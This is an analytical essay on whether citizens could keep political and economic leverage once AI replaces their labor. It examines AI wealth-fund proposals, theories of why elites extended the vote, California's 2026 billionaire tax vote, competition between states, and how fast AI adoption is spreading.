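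### Plans to give citizens a share of AI companies

Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult would get an equal part of both. Altman estimated that each adult could receive $13,500 a year within a decade. If people kept all their shares, they would own about 22% of the companies after ten years and half after about 27. He wanted to stop people from selling their future payments or borrowing against them, and he suggested limiting the tax rate by constitutional amendment so that voters couldn't keep awarding themselves more money.

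Under his smaller 2026 plan, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, would give the US government 5% of their stock, worth about $800 billion, according to Hill and Menke in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. Hill and Menke object that the government would use up the money over time. If it sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years, or around $400 a year per American. They would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's.

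Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5% annual payout from the $7 trillion fund would give each American just over $1,000. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would require a fund about fifteen times as large.

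Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, including chip makers and data center owners. It also found a gap in the plan, because the plan's fund must pay out 5% a year but may not sell shares. The money would have to come from dividends, and since the fund would own only half the stock, the companies would need to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Few fast-growing companies pay out close to 5% of their value. If the companies' value fell, the fund would bear half the loss and Americans' payments would shrink, although Sanders' office claims that the companies, and not the government, would bear the losses.

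Sanders wants the public to have a say in what the companies do as well as a share of the profits. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Citizens would have no direct vote, and a president with friendly commissioners could influence most of the AI industry. Reason magazine points out that Vladimir Putin is draining Russia's wealth fund to pay for his war in Ukraine.

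Other proposals are less detailed. Thomson Reuters reports that OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" and that Anthropic has called for national wealth funds. President Trump ordered a plan for a US fund in February 2025 and said in June 2026 that his administration would "look into" taking stakes in AI companies, but no fund existed by then, according to Columbia Gorge News. Congress hasn't passed Sanders' bill.

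Canada's government will put C$25 billion ($17.9 billion), about C$600 per Canadian, into a fund that can buy stakes in AI companies, but only Canadian ones. Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* reports that individuals will be able to buy notes that return their money even if the fund does badly and pay more if it does well. People without savings can't buy them, so the notes would do little for those who lose their wages. In the United States, a 2025 law gives each child born from 2025 to 2028 a $1,000 investment account. Each child owns the account personally, but if it grew by 7% a year, it would hold about $3,400 when the child turned 18, which is far too little to live on.

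### Whether ownership can outlast other leverage

All these plans face the objection that shares would replace citizens' income without restoring their leverage. Shares are worth something only if courts and police enforce the owners' rights. If citizens no longer have any way to hurt a government that ignores the courts, it could cancel their shares as easily as their benefits.

One argument that people could safely live on shares in AI wealth is that some owners are already in a similar position. A retired couple with a stock portfolio produce nothing and couldn't defend it by force, yet governments rarely take such property. Banks, courts and millions of other people rely on the same property rules, so breaking them for one group makes the others less secure. But those rules developed in economies that needed investors and workers, and Hungary's elected government broke them when it was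 short of money. AI revenue might reduce that financial pressure.

Citizens could also hold the same kind of shares as rich people. A law that let the government cancel ordinary people's shares would then threaten billionaires' shares too, and billionaires would have the money and the motive to fight it. This protection is limited, because governments can take property from one group and leave everyone else's alone. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 Japanese Americans into camps, and many lost their farms, shops and homes, while other Americans kept theirs.

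Some people expect AI to make legal ownership safer, because machines built to follow the law would carry out court rulings, while human officials can ignore them and soldiers can join a coup. This would protect a citizen's shares very well unless a single person or company could change the machines' instructions, in which case it would hardly protect them at all.

Shareholders with a regular income can also defend their ownership by paying for lawyers, newspapers and political parties, much as Social Security gave pensioners the money and time to protect the program. This works only if the income is large enough that people can spare some of it, and if they start getting it while politicians still need their votes. A dividend of $1,000 a year wouldn't pay for much organizing, and Alaskans couldn't prevent theirs from being cut by more than half.

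## Whether votes, legitimacy and values keep citizens' influence

Every plan to give citizens money or shares depends on a government that keeps its promises, and in a democracy people can vote out a government that breaks them. Unlike strikes and tax revolts, voting doesn't depend on having a job. If AI made a few companies enormously rich and left most people without wages, the majority could tax, regulate or take over those companies.

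### A majority without wages

In his Asterisk essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht makes this case for the United States. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come to dominate the economy and that a few American developers may collect most of the gains. He still doubts that Americans will become a permanent underclass, partly because they hold so much political power today. Their government could tax or expropriate the developers, forbid automation, or shut down AI development. Companies and moderate politicians therefore have a reason to offer voters concessions before they vote for harsher measures. Leicht calls this protection uncertain.

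Economic theory gives the argument some support, because the more AI concentrates income, the more a majority can gain from taxing it. Suppose the average income is $80,000 and the middle voter earns $60,000. A 10% tax on everyone, paid back in equal shares, costs her $6,000 and returns $8,000, so she gains $2,000. If AI doubles the average income to $160,000 but cuts her pay to $20,000, the same tax costs her $2,000 and returns $16,000, so she gains $14,000.

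Most of the world can't rely on this argument. Leicht counts 193 countries with no leading AI developer to tax and regulate. A government elected by Portuguese voters could tax the use of AI in Portugal, but it couldn't take over a company in San Francisco.

The argument also assumes that a country's leaders will carry out what voters decide. Kuwaitis used their votes to protect public jobs that the economy hardly needed, until the emir closed their parliament.

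### Why elites gave people the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites let poorer people vote, even though they could expect higher taxes as a result, because they feared revolution. A promise to help the poor wouldn't have prevented one, because the elites could break it once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise believable by letting the poor set taxes themselves.

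In their model, the poor have a real chance to revolt in some years but not in others. Suppose a poor person earns 50 a year, the average income is 100, and the highest workable tax rate is 40%. If the government taxes everyone at that rate and shares the revenue equally, she has 70 a year. A revolution would destroy about half the economy and leave her with 60.

Suppose the elite keeps power and pays the tax only in years when people could revolt. Ignoring interest, if those are 3 years in 10, she averages 56 a year. That is less than the 60 she would get from a revolution, so the elite has to give her the vote, which gets her 70 every year. If she could revolt in 8 years out of 10, she would average 66, and the elite could keep its power by paying the tax in just those years.

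The poor therefore win the vote when they can threaten revolt only occasionally, and win welfare payments when they can threaten it almost constantly. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

British history fits the theory fairly well. Riots preceded the reform of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Rioting in London's Hyde Park in 1866 came a year before another reform, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. But Grey was addressing a Parliament full of landowners, so he had reason to present reform as the safe choice whatever his motives were.

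### Whether the vote outlasts the threat

Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't show whether people would keep the vote once they no longer threatened the elite, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote back. They acknowledge in a footnote that coups happen, but argue that it is hard to exclude people once political parties have formed. Their explanation depends heavily on the vote being permanent, because if the elite could cancel it when there was no threat of revolt, granting it would be no more believable than any other promise.

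People can have the vote and still lose most of its power, as French men did after the revolution of 1848. Nearly all of them gained the vote that year, and in June the army crushed a workers' uprising in Paris. In 1850 the assembly took the vote away from 2.8 million men. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte overthrew the assembly the following year and gave them back their votes, but he then ruled as an autocrat for most of the next two decades.

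In a later book, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy lasts when elites have no strong incentive to overthrow it. The condition for coups in oil states can show how AI might change that incentive. Without public oil money, the rich tolerate democracy if S, the share of national income that voters would take from them, is smaller than K, the cost of a coup.

Suppose wages are 60 in an economy of 100. AI replaces all the workers, and output grows to 500. Replacing the lost wages would cost the owners 12% of output. They would accept this rather than stage a coup if strikes, disobedience and lost investment made a coup cost 30%. If machines did the work and the fighting, a coup might cost only 10%, and the owners would then gain from ending democracy. Voters might also demand their old 60% share of output instead of their old income, in which case the owners would gain even from a coup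 that cost 30%.

AI would probably increase economic growth, which makes it cheaper for governments to satisfy voters. But it would probably also replace workers and soldiers, and governments that depend less on citizens' labor and military service risk less by ignoring them. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

The theory is more discouraging for people who can't vote yet. An occasional threat of revolt can win them the vote, but if AI surveillance removed the threat completely, their rulers would have no reason to offer votes or welfare.

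### Interests and ideas

Other explanations of democracy also rely on what elites needed. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted. He thinks elites shared power partly because they needed large armies and educated workers, and partly because they had less to fear from voters once wealth became easier to move, since high taxes would drive it away. Democracies then did well against other systems. One study he cites found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20%. Democracies have also won more of their wars and handled information better than central planners such as the Soviet Union's.

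von Knebel argues that AI could weaken all of these advantages. He thinks the advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central government process far more data than Soviet planners could.

He doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy, because countries where many people own guns are no more likely to be democratic. That comparison is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, whose examples are mostly riots and mass movements that didn't depend on private guns. His conclusion that democracy came from elites' needs rather than a pursuit of justice is also partly a result of his method, because he concentrated on causes that automation would affect and set aside others, such as a country's earlier experience of political pluralism.

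Acemoglu and Robinson reject the rival view that poor men got the vote mainly because elites' values changed, but think changing values probably contributed, especially to votes for women. In 1959, for example, Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections. In 1971 they voted two to one in favor, though they faced no revolution or war and the change halved the weight of their own votes.

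Values have also led countries to accept large costs. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, while it was still profitable, after a campaign that collected hundreds of thousands of signatures. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years. The enslaved people had no votes in Britain and few ways to put pressure on its government.

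These cases show that people sometimes give up power or money because they think it is right. But the Swiss men kept their jobs and their own votes, and 1.8% of national income is much less than the 12% in the example above. In that example, a few owners would have to pay the 12% every year to people who could do nothing for them in return.

### Whose preferences become policy

Even in a secure democracy, votes may have less influence than they seem to. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of Americans, identified which major interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

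The views of middle-income people seemed to matter a lot when considered alone. But when Gilens and Page considered them together with the views of the well-off and of interest groups, going from the lowest to the highest support among middle-income people raised the probability that a policy would be adopted by only 3 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. The same change raised it by 76 points among the well-off and 56 points among interest groups.

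Middle-income people still often got what they wanted, because their views were similar to those of richer people. The correlation between the two groups' views was 0.78, which makes it hard to separate their influence. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the data in 2017 and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the richer group got its way 53% of the time and the middle group 47%. The study's three measures together explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

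The study suggests that middle-income Americans get the policies they want partly because the well-off want them too, though critics are probably right that it doesn't prove Americans live under an oligarchy. The richer group in the study had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so most of them probably lived on salaries and worried about schools and medical bills, like other people. If AI left a small group living on what it owns, its interests could differ much more from everyone else's, and other people could rely less on wanting the same things.

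### California's billionaire tax

Voters can sometimes tax the rich without going through a legislature. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, excluding real estate. California is home to most of the leading American AI companies and has roughly 250 billionaires. A health care workers' union proposed the tax, mainly to replace health care funding that federal cuts will remove.

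The tax lost by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Very wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million to defeat it, including $102 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The campaign for the tax raised $33.5 million.

Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion, but a Stanford study described by CBS News concluded that it might raise only about $30 billion and that billionaires who had already left had put 30% of the state's billionaire wealth out of its reach. If the tax would raise $100 billion, the opponents' spending had to increase the chance of defeat by only 0.4 percentage points to be worth it to billionaires as a group. If it would raise $30 billion, the spending had to increase that chance by about 1.3 points.

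Billionaires also found it easier to organize. Gilens and Page cite the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that large groups struggle to act together because each member can leave the work to others. If 250 billionaires owed $100 billion, the average bill would be $400 million, enough to be worth fighting alone. That money would be worth about $2,500 to each of California's 39 million residents, so few had much reason to donate.

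The money probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. The tax's opponents called it "an everyone tax" and rarely mentioned billionaires in their advertising, according to Mint's *How California ultra-rich prepare to fight against proposed ‘world’s first billionaire tax’*. The tax's lead in polls fell from 7 points in late August to 3 points in late September. But support for ballot measures often falls as the vote approaches, as Gilens pointed out in CBS News' *California voters to decide in November on proposal to increase taxes*. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state teachers' association and the state medical association also opposed the tax, which gave voters who usually trusted them reasons to hesitate. The economist John Matsusaka told Jefferson Public Radio that campaigns can't use money to change people's core values but can use it to exploit their uncertainty.

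Voters were willing to tax high incomes. On the same day, Californians extended a tax on incomes above $371,000, while voters in Washington state and Colorado supported higher taxes on incomes over $1 million, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. But an income tax misses most of the wealth AI creates, because founders can hold shares for years as they rise in value. Economists who supported Proposition 40 calculated that billionaires' state income tax payments between 2019 and 2025 equaled 1.6% of their gain in wealth.

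Californians also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which billionaires had paid to put on the ballot. It bars new state taxes on personal property, including business interests, intellectual property and financial assets (Los Angeles Times, *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets*, 2026). Most wealth from AI would take one of these forms. Legislators can't override the ban because it is now part of the state constitution. Its supporters presented it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires provided $159 million for it. Voters rejected Proposition 41, another measure the billionaires had paid for.

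Before the tax was defeated, its opponents had also prepared to sue if it passed. The California Business Roundtable, a lobbying group for large companies, hired Elizabeth Prelogar, who had represented the Biden administration before the Supreme Court. According to Mondaq's *The California Billionaire Tax Act*, a lawsuit would likely have objected that the tax applied to anyone living in California on January 1, 2026, months before the vote, and to wealth that people had earned or held outside the state.

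California's vote suggests that a majority may not manage to tax AI wealth as soon as it needs to. The state's voters still had their wages and unions, and nearly all the campaign money came from the people they wanted to tax. The result doesn't mean that such taxes can't pass, because it was close and wealth is hard to tax at the state level. Brin could avoid a California tax by moving to another state, but the federal government taxes US citizens wherever they live.

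The ban on wealth taxes isn't permanent either. The union plans to try again in 2028 if the health care cuts continue. A lawyer quoted in Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes* says a single amendment could both lift the ban and impose a tax.

### Why rich democracies have lasted

The strongest evidence that citizens keep their votes is the survival of rich democracies. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues studied countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that no democracy collapsed at an income per person above Argentina's in 1975, about $6,000 in 1985 dollars. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level, while 39 of the 69 poorer democracies collapsed.

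Przeworski later suggested that in a rich country even the losers of an election live well, so they have too much to lose by fighting over the result. If he is right, AI could make democracy safer by making countries richer. But the rich democracies in his data relied on their citizens' work and taxes. Average income could also rise while most people became poorer, and then the losers of an election would risk less by fighting over the result.

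Wealth has protected democracy less well against elected leaders. Viktor Orbán won Hungary's 2010 election and used his two-thirds majority in parliament to write a new constitution and weaken the courts, while his allies bought up much of the press. Hungary was far richer than Argentina was in 1975, but by 2018 V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates governments, no longer counted it as a democracy. Hungarian employers were so short of workers in those years that the government let them ask for up to 400 hours of overtime a year. The economy's need for people, which Amodei thinks is what backs up democracy, didn't stop the Hungarian government from weakening it.

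A 2021 study that von Knebel cites found that richer democracies are less likely to start becoming autocratic, but that wealth doesn't help once the process has begun. Only about a fifth of the democracies that started becoming autocratic avoided collapse. Von Knebel counts 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2023. AI can't have caused much of this, so countries could enter a period of automation with their democracies already damaged.

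### What officials and owners refuse to do

Legitimacy is the belief that a government has the right to be obeyed. It matters most when a leader gives an order that breaks the rules, because officials who believe in the rules may refuse. After the 2020 US election, President Trump asked Georgia's top election official, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. Raffensperger, a Republican who had voted for Trump, refused. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament voted it down within hours. Some commanders later testified that they hadn't carried out orders to drag the members from the building.

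These officials refused because they thought the orders were wrong, or because they expected courts and colleagues to think so, not because the economy needed anyone's work. This supports the claim that votes give citizens influence that doesn't depend on their labor.

But the force of people's belief in democracy depends on how many people a ruler needs, as with soldiers facing a crowd. If AI did most of the government's work, a ruler could find enough officials who didn't believe in democracy even if nearly everyone else did.

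Officials also pass their norms on to the people they train, but a norm can end quickly. George Washington left office after two terms, and no president won a third for more than 140 years. Voters ended that tradition in 1940 by re-electing Franklin Roosevelt, a popular president, during a world war. Americans added a two-term limit to the Constitution in 1951. If AI replaced most junior officials, fewer people would learn such norms and fewer might later insist on them.

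Owners can also give people money or power voluntarily if their values lead them to. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and is worth about $200 billion, supported California's tax. "The more you make, the more taxes you pay, so I'm okay with that," he told CBS News. Brin left the state and spent $102 million opposing the tax.

Generous owners also tend to lose influence to the others, because an owner who gives away half her fortune has half as much left to spend on politics. She can't make promises for her heirs or for whoever controls the company next. Acemoglu and Robinson think elites once solved this same problem by giving people the vote.

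## Competition between states and between elites

Rulers have needed soldiers to fight foreign rivals and supporters to defeat domestic ones, and ordinary people have sometimes won rights and money by supplying that help. Labor-replacing AI would change what rulers and their rivals need, though it would affect armies and elections differently.

### Votes for soldiers

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected army sizes for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. These are the averages for years when the countries were at war:

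| Century | Soldiers | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They credit the railway for the growth in army size. Before railways, armies mostly fed themselves from the land they crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. France made the first major military use of railways in 1859. Armies at war averaged about two million more soldiers after that date than before it, although the two world wars account for much of the difference.

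Before railways made huge armies possible, a ruler with money could often hire foreign soldiers instead of relying on his own people. Foreigners made up about half the troops of the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic and over four fifths of Sweden's in some battles of the Thirty Years War. Most great powers introduced universal conscription, with no right for the rich to buy their way out, only after railways arrived. Austria did so in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916.

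Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, explain why conscription could lead governments to extend the vote. A government can force a man into uniform but can't easily see how hard he fights, so it has to give him something to fight for. It could promise him money after the war, but it could also break that promise once the war is over. The vote is more believable because it gives him a say in later policy. Acemoglu and Robinson use the same reasoning in their account of revolution.

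In a much simplified version of the model, paying the soldiers would cost the elite 10, and giving them the vote would cost 20 because voters would raise taxes further. Just after a war, the elite thinks there is a 50% chance of another one, but after years of peace it thinks the chance is only 10%. If it breaks its promise to pay, the soldiers won't fight in the next war and the elite will lose L.

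The elite has to grant the vote soon after the war, so it will keep a promise to do so if 50% of L is more than 20, which requires L to be above 40. It has to keep paying soldiers through the long peace, so it will keep a promise to pay them only if 10% of L is more than 10, which requires L to be above 100. If L is below 40, soldiers believe neither promise and get nothing. If L is between 40 and 100, they get the vote. If L is above 100, the elite can satisfy them with money alone.

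Ticchi and Vindigni apply this argument to Prussia, which had no natural borders and faced an unusually serious threat of invasion. After Napoleon defeated it in 1806, it abolished serfdom and conscripted its men, and Germany later introduced sickness and accident insurance. German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but most power lay with another chamber that Prussia controlled, and Prussia's own voting system favored the rich.

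The statistical evidence supports a narrower claim. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg et al., 2018) studies countries where some men still couldn't vote, from the early nineteenth century onward. It estimates that a country had an 11.9% chance of extending the vote to more men in a given year if it was at war and had conscription, 2.3% if it had conscription but was at peace, and about 1.5% if it had no conscription. At those rates, a country would have about a 40% chance of extending the vote during a four-year war with conscription, and 6% without it.

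They found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms, even just after wars, when armed men were coming home. This suggests governments were compensating soldiers rather than giving in to fear of them. But the data contain only 47 extensions of the vote, and wars bring many other upheavals. Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands all adopted universal suffrage between 1915 and 1919, although none of them fought in the First World War, so a bargain with soldiers can't be the whole explanation for extending the vote.

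In a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites with conscript armies took less for themselves, provided more public goods and tried to unify the population through nation-building. Nation-building may have reduced the concessions elites had to make, since a patriotic soldier will presumably fight for less.

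### What drones and automated forces change

The great powers' armies began to shrink around 1970, and Onorato and colleagues think precision weapons made large armies less useful. They are cautious because great powers have fought few wars since. Britain ended conscription in 1960, the United States in 1973 and Germany in 2011, and none of them took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted.

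The economic gains were less durable than voting rights. The top US income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918 and 94% in 1944, partly because people thought the rich should sacrifice something too. By 1988 it had fallen to 28%. Many other factors contributed to the fall, but the contrast fits Ticchi and Vindigni's view that economic concessions are easier to take back than votes. These countries still needed their citizens as workers, so we can't tell from them whether voting rights would survive if that need ended too.

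Von Knebel expects that states with automated forces will no longer need to grant votes in return for military service, though he thinks citizens who pay for wars through taxes might keep some influence. An online essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, suggests that states may become able to produce weapons without popular support. One reader objects that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the owner was willing to kill or expel everyone. Another thinks skilled drone pilots could become as politically important as the heavy infantry of ancient Athens. If so, the pilots would gain leverage, but most people could not do their job.

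The war in Ukraine suggests that drones have not yet replaced soldiers. Both sides use drones in enormous numbers, yet Ukraine had to lower its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024. Russia has recruited hundreds of thousands of volunteers with large signing bonuses, which shows that a government with oil money can pay for soldiers without giving them political power.

### States competing for people who can leave

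The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) introduced the contrast between leaving (exit) and pressing for change (voice). If people can move, states that want them have a reason to treat them well. New western states in the nineteenth-century United States were short of settlers, and the economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff argue that this is why they led the way in letting white men vote without owning property. Several also let immigrants vote before they became citizens. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, partly to attract more of them.

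Leaving can also weaken the people who stay. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their critics to go into exile, since critics caused them less trouble abroad.

States compete for people when they gain from having them. Suppose a typical resident pays $20,000 a year in taxes and uses $15,000 of public services, so each newcomer improves the budget by $5,000. If AI eliminates wages, the same person might pay $2,000 in consumption taxes, use the same services and need a basic income of $20,000. Each newcomer would then cost the state $33,000 a year. States would try to keep such people out, and residents would gain no leverage by threatening to leave. States would still compete for the owners of AI companies.

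### Elites who wanted more voters

Politicians have sometimes extended the vote because they expected the new voters to support them. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives had a minority in Parliament, and Benjamin Disraeli accepted amendments that enfranchised far more men than his own bill had proposed. He did this largely to outmaneuver the Liberals, who still won the next election.

The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed a different motive in 2004, arguing that most of Britain's elite stood to gain from a larger electorate because it would change what politicians offered. Suppose a town has 100 voters and £100 to spend, and a sewer costing £100 would be worth £1.50 to each of them. A candidate who promises the sewer loses to one who promises £1.96 each to 51 voters. A voter who doesn't know whether he will be among the 51 can expect only about £1 from the second promise.

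If the town extends the vote to 1,000 people, the cash split among a majority is only about 20 pence each, so the sewer wins and the original voters get £1.50 each. They benefit from sharing the vote, provided the new voters don't raise their taxes by more than the gain. Spending on sanitation did grow in British towns as the electorate expanded.

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argued in 2014 that newly rich groups, such as industrialists, pushed for representative government because they feared the old elite would use the state to take their property. On this view, the rich demand democracy more to protect themselves from one another than to appease the poor. This is less reassuring for everyone else, because the newly rich may want a parliament but not universal suffrage.

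These theories don't require voters to be productive. A politician who needs 51% of the vote gains as much from an unemployed person's vote as from an engineer's. This is the best reason to expect rivalry between elites to protect people after AI takes their work, but it holds only while votes decide which elites hold power.

Competition between elites can also stop protecting citizens when one side no longer needs their votes, even if the economy still needs their labor. Republicans supported the Fifteenth Amendment, which in 1870 barred states from denying men the vote because of race, partly because they expected Black men to vote for them in the South. By the late 1890s the party could win national elections without the South, and it did little to stop Southern states from disenfranchising Black citizens. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896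 to 1,342 in 1904, although the state's plantations still depended on Black workers.

### Whether paying idle citizens means falling behind

Drago and Laine argue that competition between states will hurt people once they are no longer productive. They warn that a state that taxes AI companies to pay for a basic income "could fall behind other states" that don't. They give no figures for how far behind it might fall.

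A basic income of $20,000 a person would take 25% of an economy that produces $80,000 a person. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same payment would take 2.5%. Suppose two rival countries each reinvest half of their output in chips, power stations and AI research, and every dollar reinvested adds 40 cents to yearly output. Both grow by 20% a year until one starts paying a basic income, funded entirely by cutting reinvestment.

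| Basic income | Gap behind the rival after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of output at first, then a fixed amount | 42% | 50% |
| Always 25% of output | 58% | 93% |
| 2.5% of output at first, then a fixed amount | 4% | 5% |
| Always 2.5% of output | 8% | 22% |

A fixed payment that begins after the economy has grown leaves the country permanently about 5% behind, or a little over three months of growth. The loss doesn't keep compounding because the payment shrinks each year as a share of output. A payment that starts early or rises with output costs much more, so Drago and Laine's warning applies more to people who want a constant share of the economy than to those who only want a comfortable income.

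These numbers probably overstate the gap, because a government could take some of the money from what owners spend on themselves, which would leave reinvestment unchanged. Returns on investment may also fall as a country builds more, which would let the slower country catch up. But if a three-month lead allowed a rival to dominate the world, even the smallest gap in the table could be dangerous. Drago and Laine think such a lead is unlikely, because they expect AI to develop gradually and several actors to stay in the race.

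Past competition for investment hasn't forced states to abandon their people. Average corporate tax rates in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% two decades later, as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts, but public social spending is higher as a share of GDP than it was in 2000. However, governments in those years still needed healthy workers and had to please voters.

Drago and Laine also answer the objection that AI will make everyone rich enough to relax. They say that neither competition nor greed has "any intrinsic stopping point", and they cite a model by MacInnes and co-authors in which only the most competitive societies survive. In that model, a new technology can make better lives possible and still leave people worse off if the societies that compete best with it are those that treat people badly. But the outcome depends on how much output a state loses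 by supporting its citizens. A state that loses 5% can probably survive among rivals that don't support theirs. The harder problem is that its rulers may see no reason to give up even that much if they get nothing in return.

### When rivalry protects people

Rivalry protects people only if several centers of power really compete. After the Black Death killed perhaps half of England's population, Parliament capped wages in 1351, but landlords were so short of workers that many paid more anyway. Russia's landlords had better support from the state, whose 1649 law code let them recover runaway peasants no matter how long ago they had left. This largely ended competition for peasants' labor.

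People also have to be able to change sides, by moving to another country or by supporting a different faction. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because so many of its workers were leaving for the West. A person without wages may be unable to leave even if her own country allows it, because no other country will let her in. Being able to support a different faction at home would then matter more, and that requires a secret ballot and an opposition that can organize.

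Finally, competition gives citizens leverage only if the rivals want something citizens can give them. Parties competing in an election need the public's votes, but AI companies can win a military contract by satisfying only the defense ministry. In a war fought by machines, the side with more chips and energy might win regardless of what its population thought.

Where elites do not need citizens' support, rivalry between them can make citizens' lives worse. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) explains why about half of autocracies became more repressive after opening up their economies. Reform threatened party officials and generals by helping outsiders gain wealth and influence, and dictators who feared a coup reassured these insiders by cracking down on the opposition. Mexico's presidents cracked down on opponents they had long tolerated. Kaire thinks AI could create a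 new elite in China that owes its success to Xi Jinping, which would let him rely less on the old one, but neither elite would need the public's votes.

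## How fast leverage could be lost, and in what order

Citizens need time to replace lost leverage with laws or ownership. How much time they have depends on how fast AI improves, how fast companies adopt it, how fast workers' share of income and taxes falls, and how fast governments respond. So far, AI's abilities have changed much faster than the other three.

### From what AI can do to what companies do with it

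METR, a research organization, rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete tasks of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in early 2026, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, the most that METR's current tasks can reliably measure. Task length therefore doubled every four to five months. But these tasks are well defined, and an employer facing a strike needs AI that succeeds much more than half the time.

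Companies are adopting AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in any part of their work in the previous two weeks. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the Bureau's recent surveys and found that 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees were using AI by early October, up from around 30% in February. Among smaller companies, the figure was between 21% and 34%. These figures are difficult to compare with earlier and later years because the Bureau broadened the question in November 2025 and, after an executive order, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in October 2026.

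A company counts as a user even if only one employee drafts emails with AI, so these adoption figures are a poor measure of leverage. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

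Companies usually take time to benefit from new technology because they have to reorganize around it. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors did not supply half of American factories' mechanical power until about four decades after the first central power station opened. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that only about a third of companies' AI experiments succeed, partly because companies don't train their staff. He expects adoption to rise as cheaper, more specialized AI agents arrive.

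This delay could be much shorter for AI, which can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social contributions when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI.

### Jobs, pay and taxes

Companies that adopt AI often stop hiring before they lay anyone off. A company that loses 10% of its staff each year and replaces no one takes almost seven years to shrink by half. A recession could speed this up. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most losses of routine US jobs since the 1980s came within about a year of a recession.

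Young workers would feel a hiring freeze first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of Americans. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Exame's *Mercado de trabalho sente efeito da IA primeiro entre jovens* (2026) reports that the gap was 15% in July 2025 and comes mainly from reduced hiring. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses.

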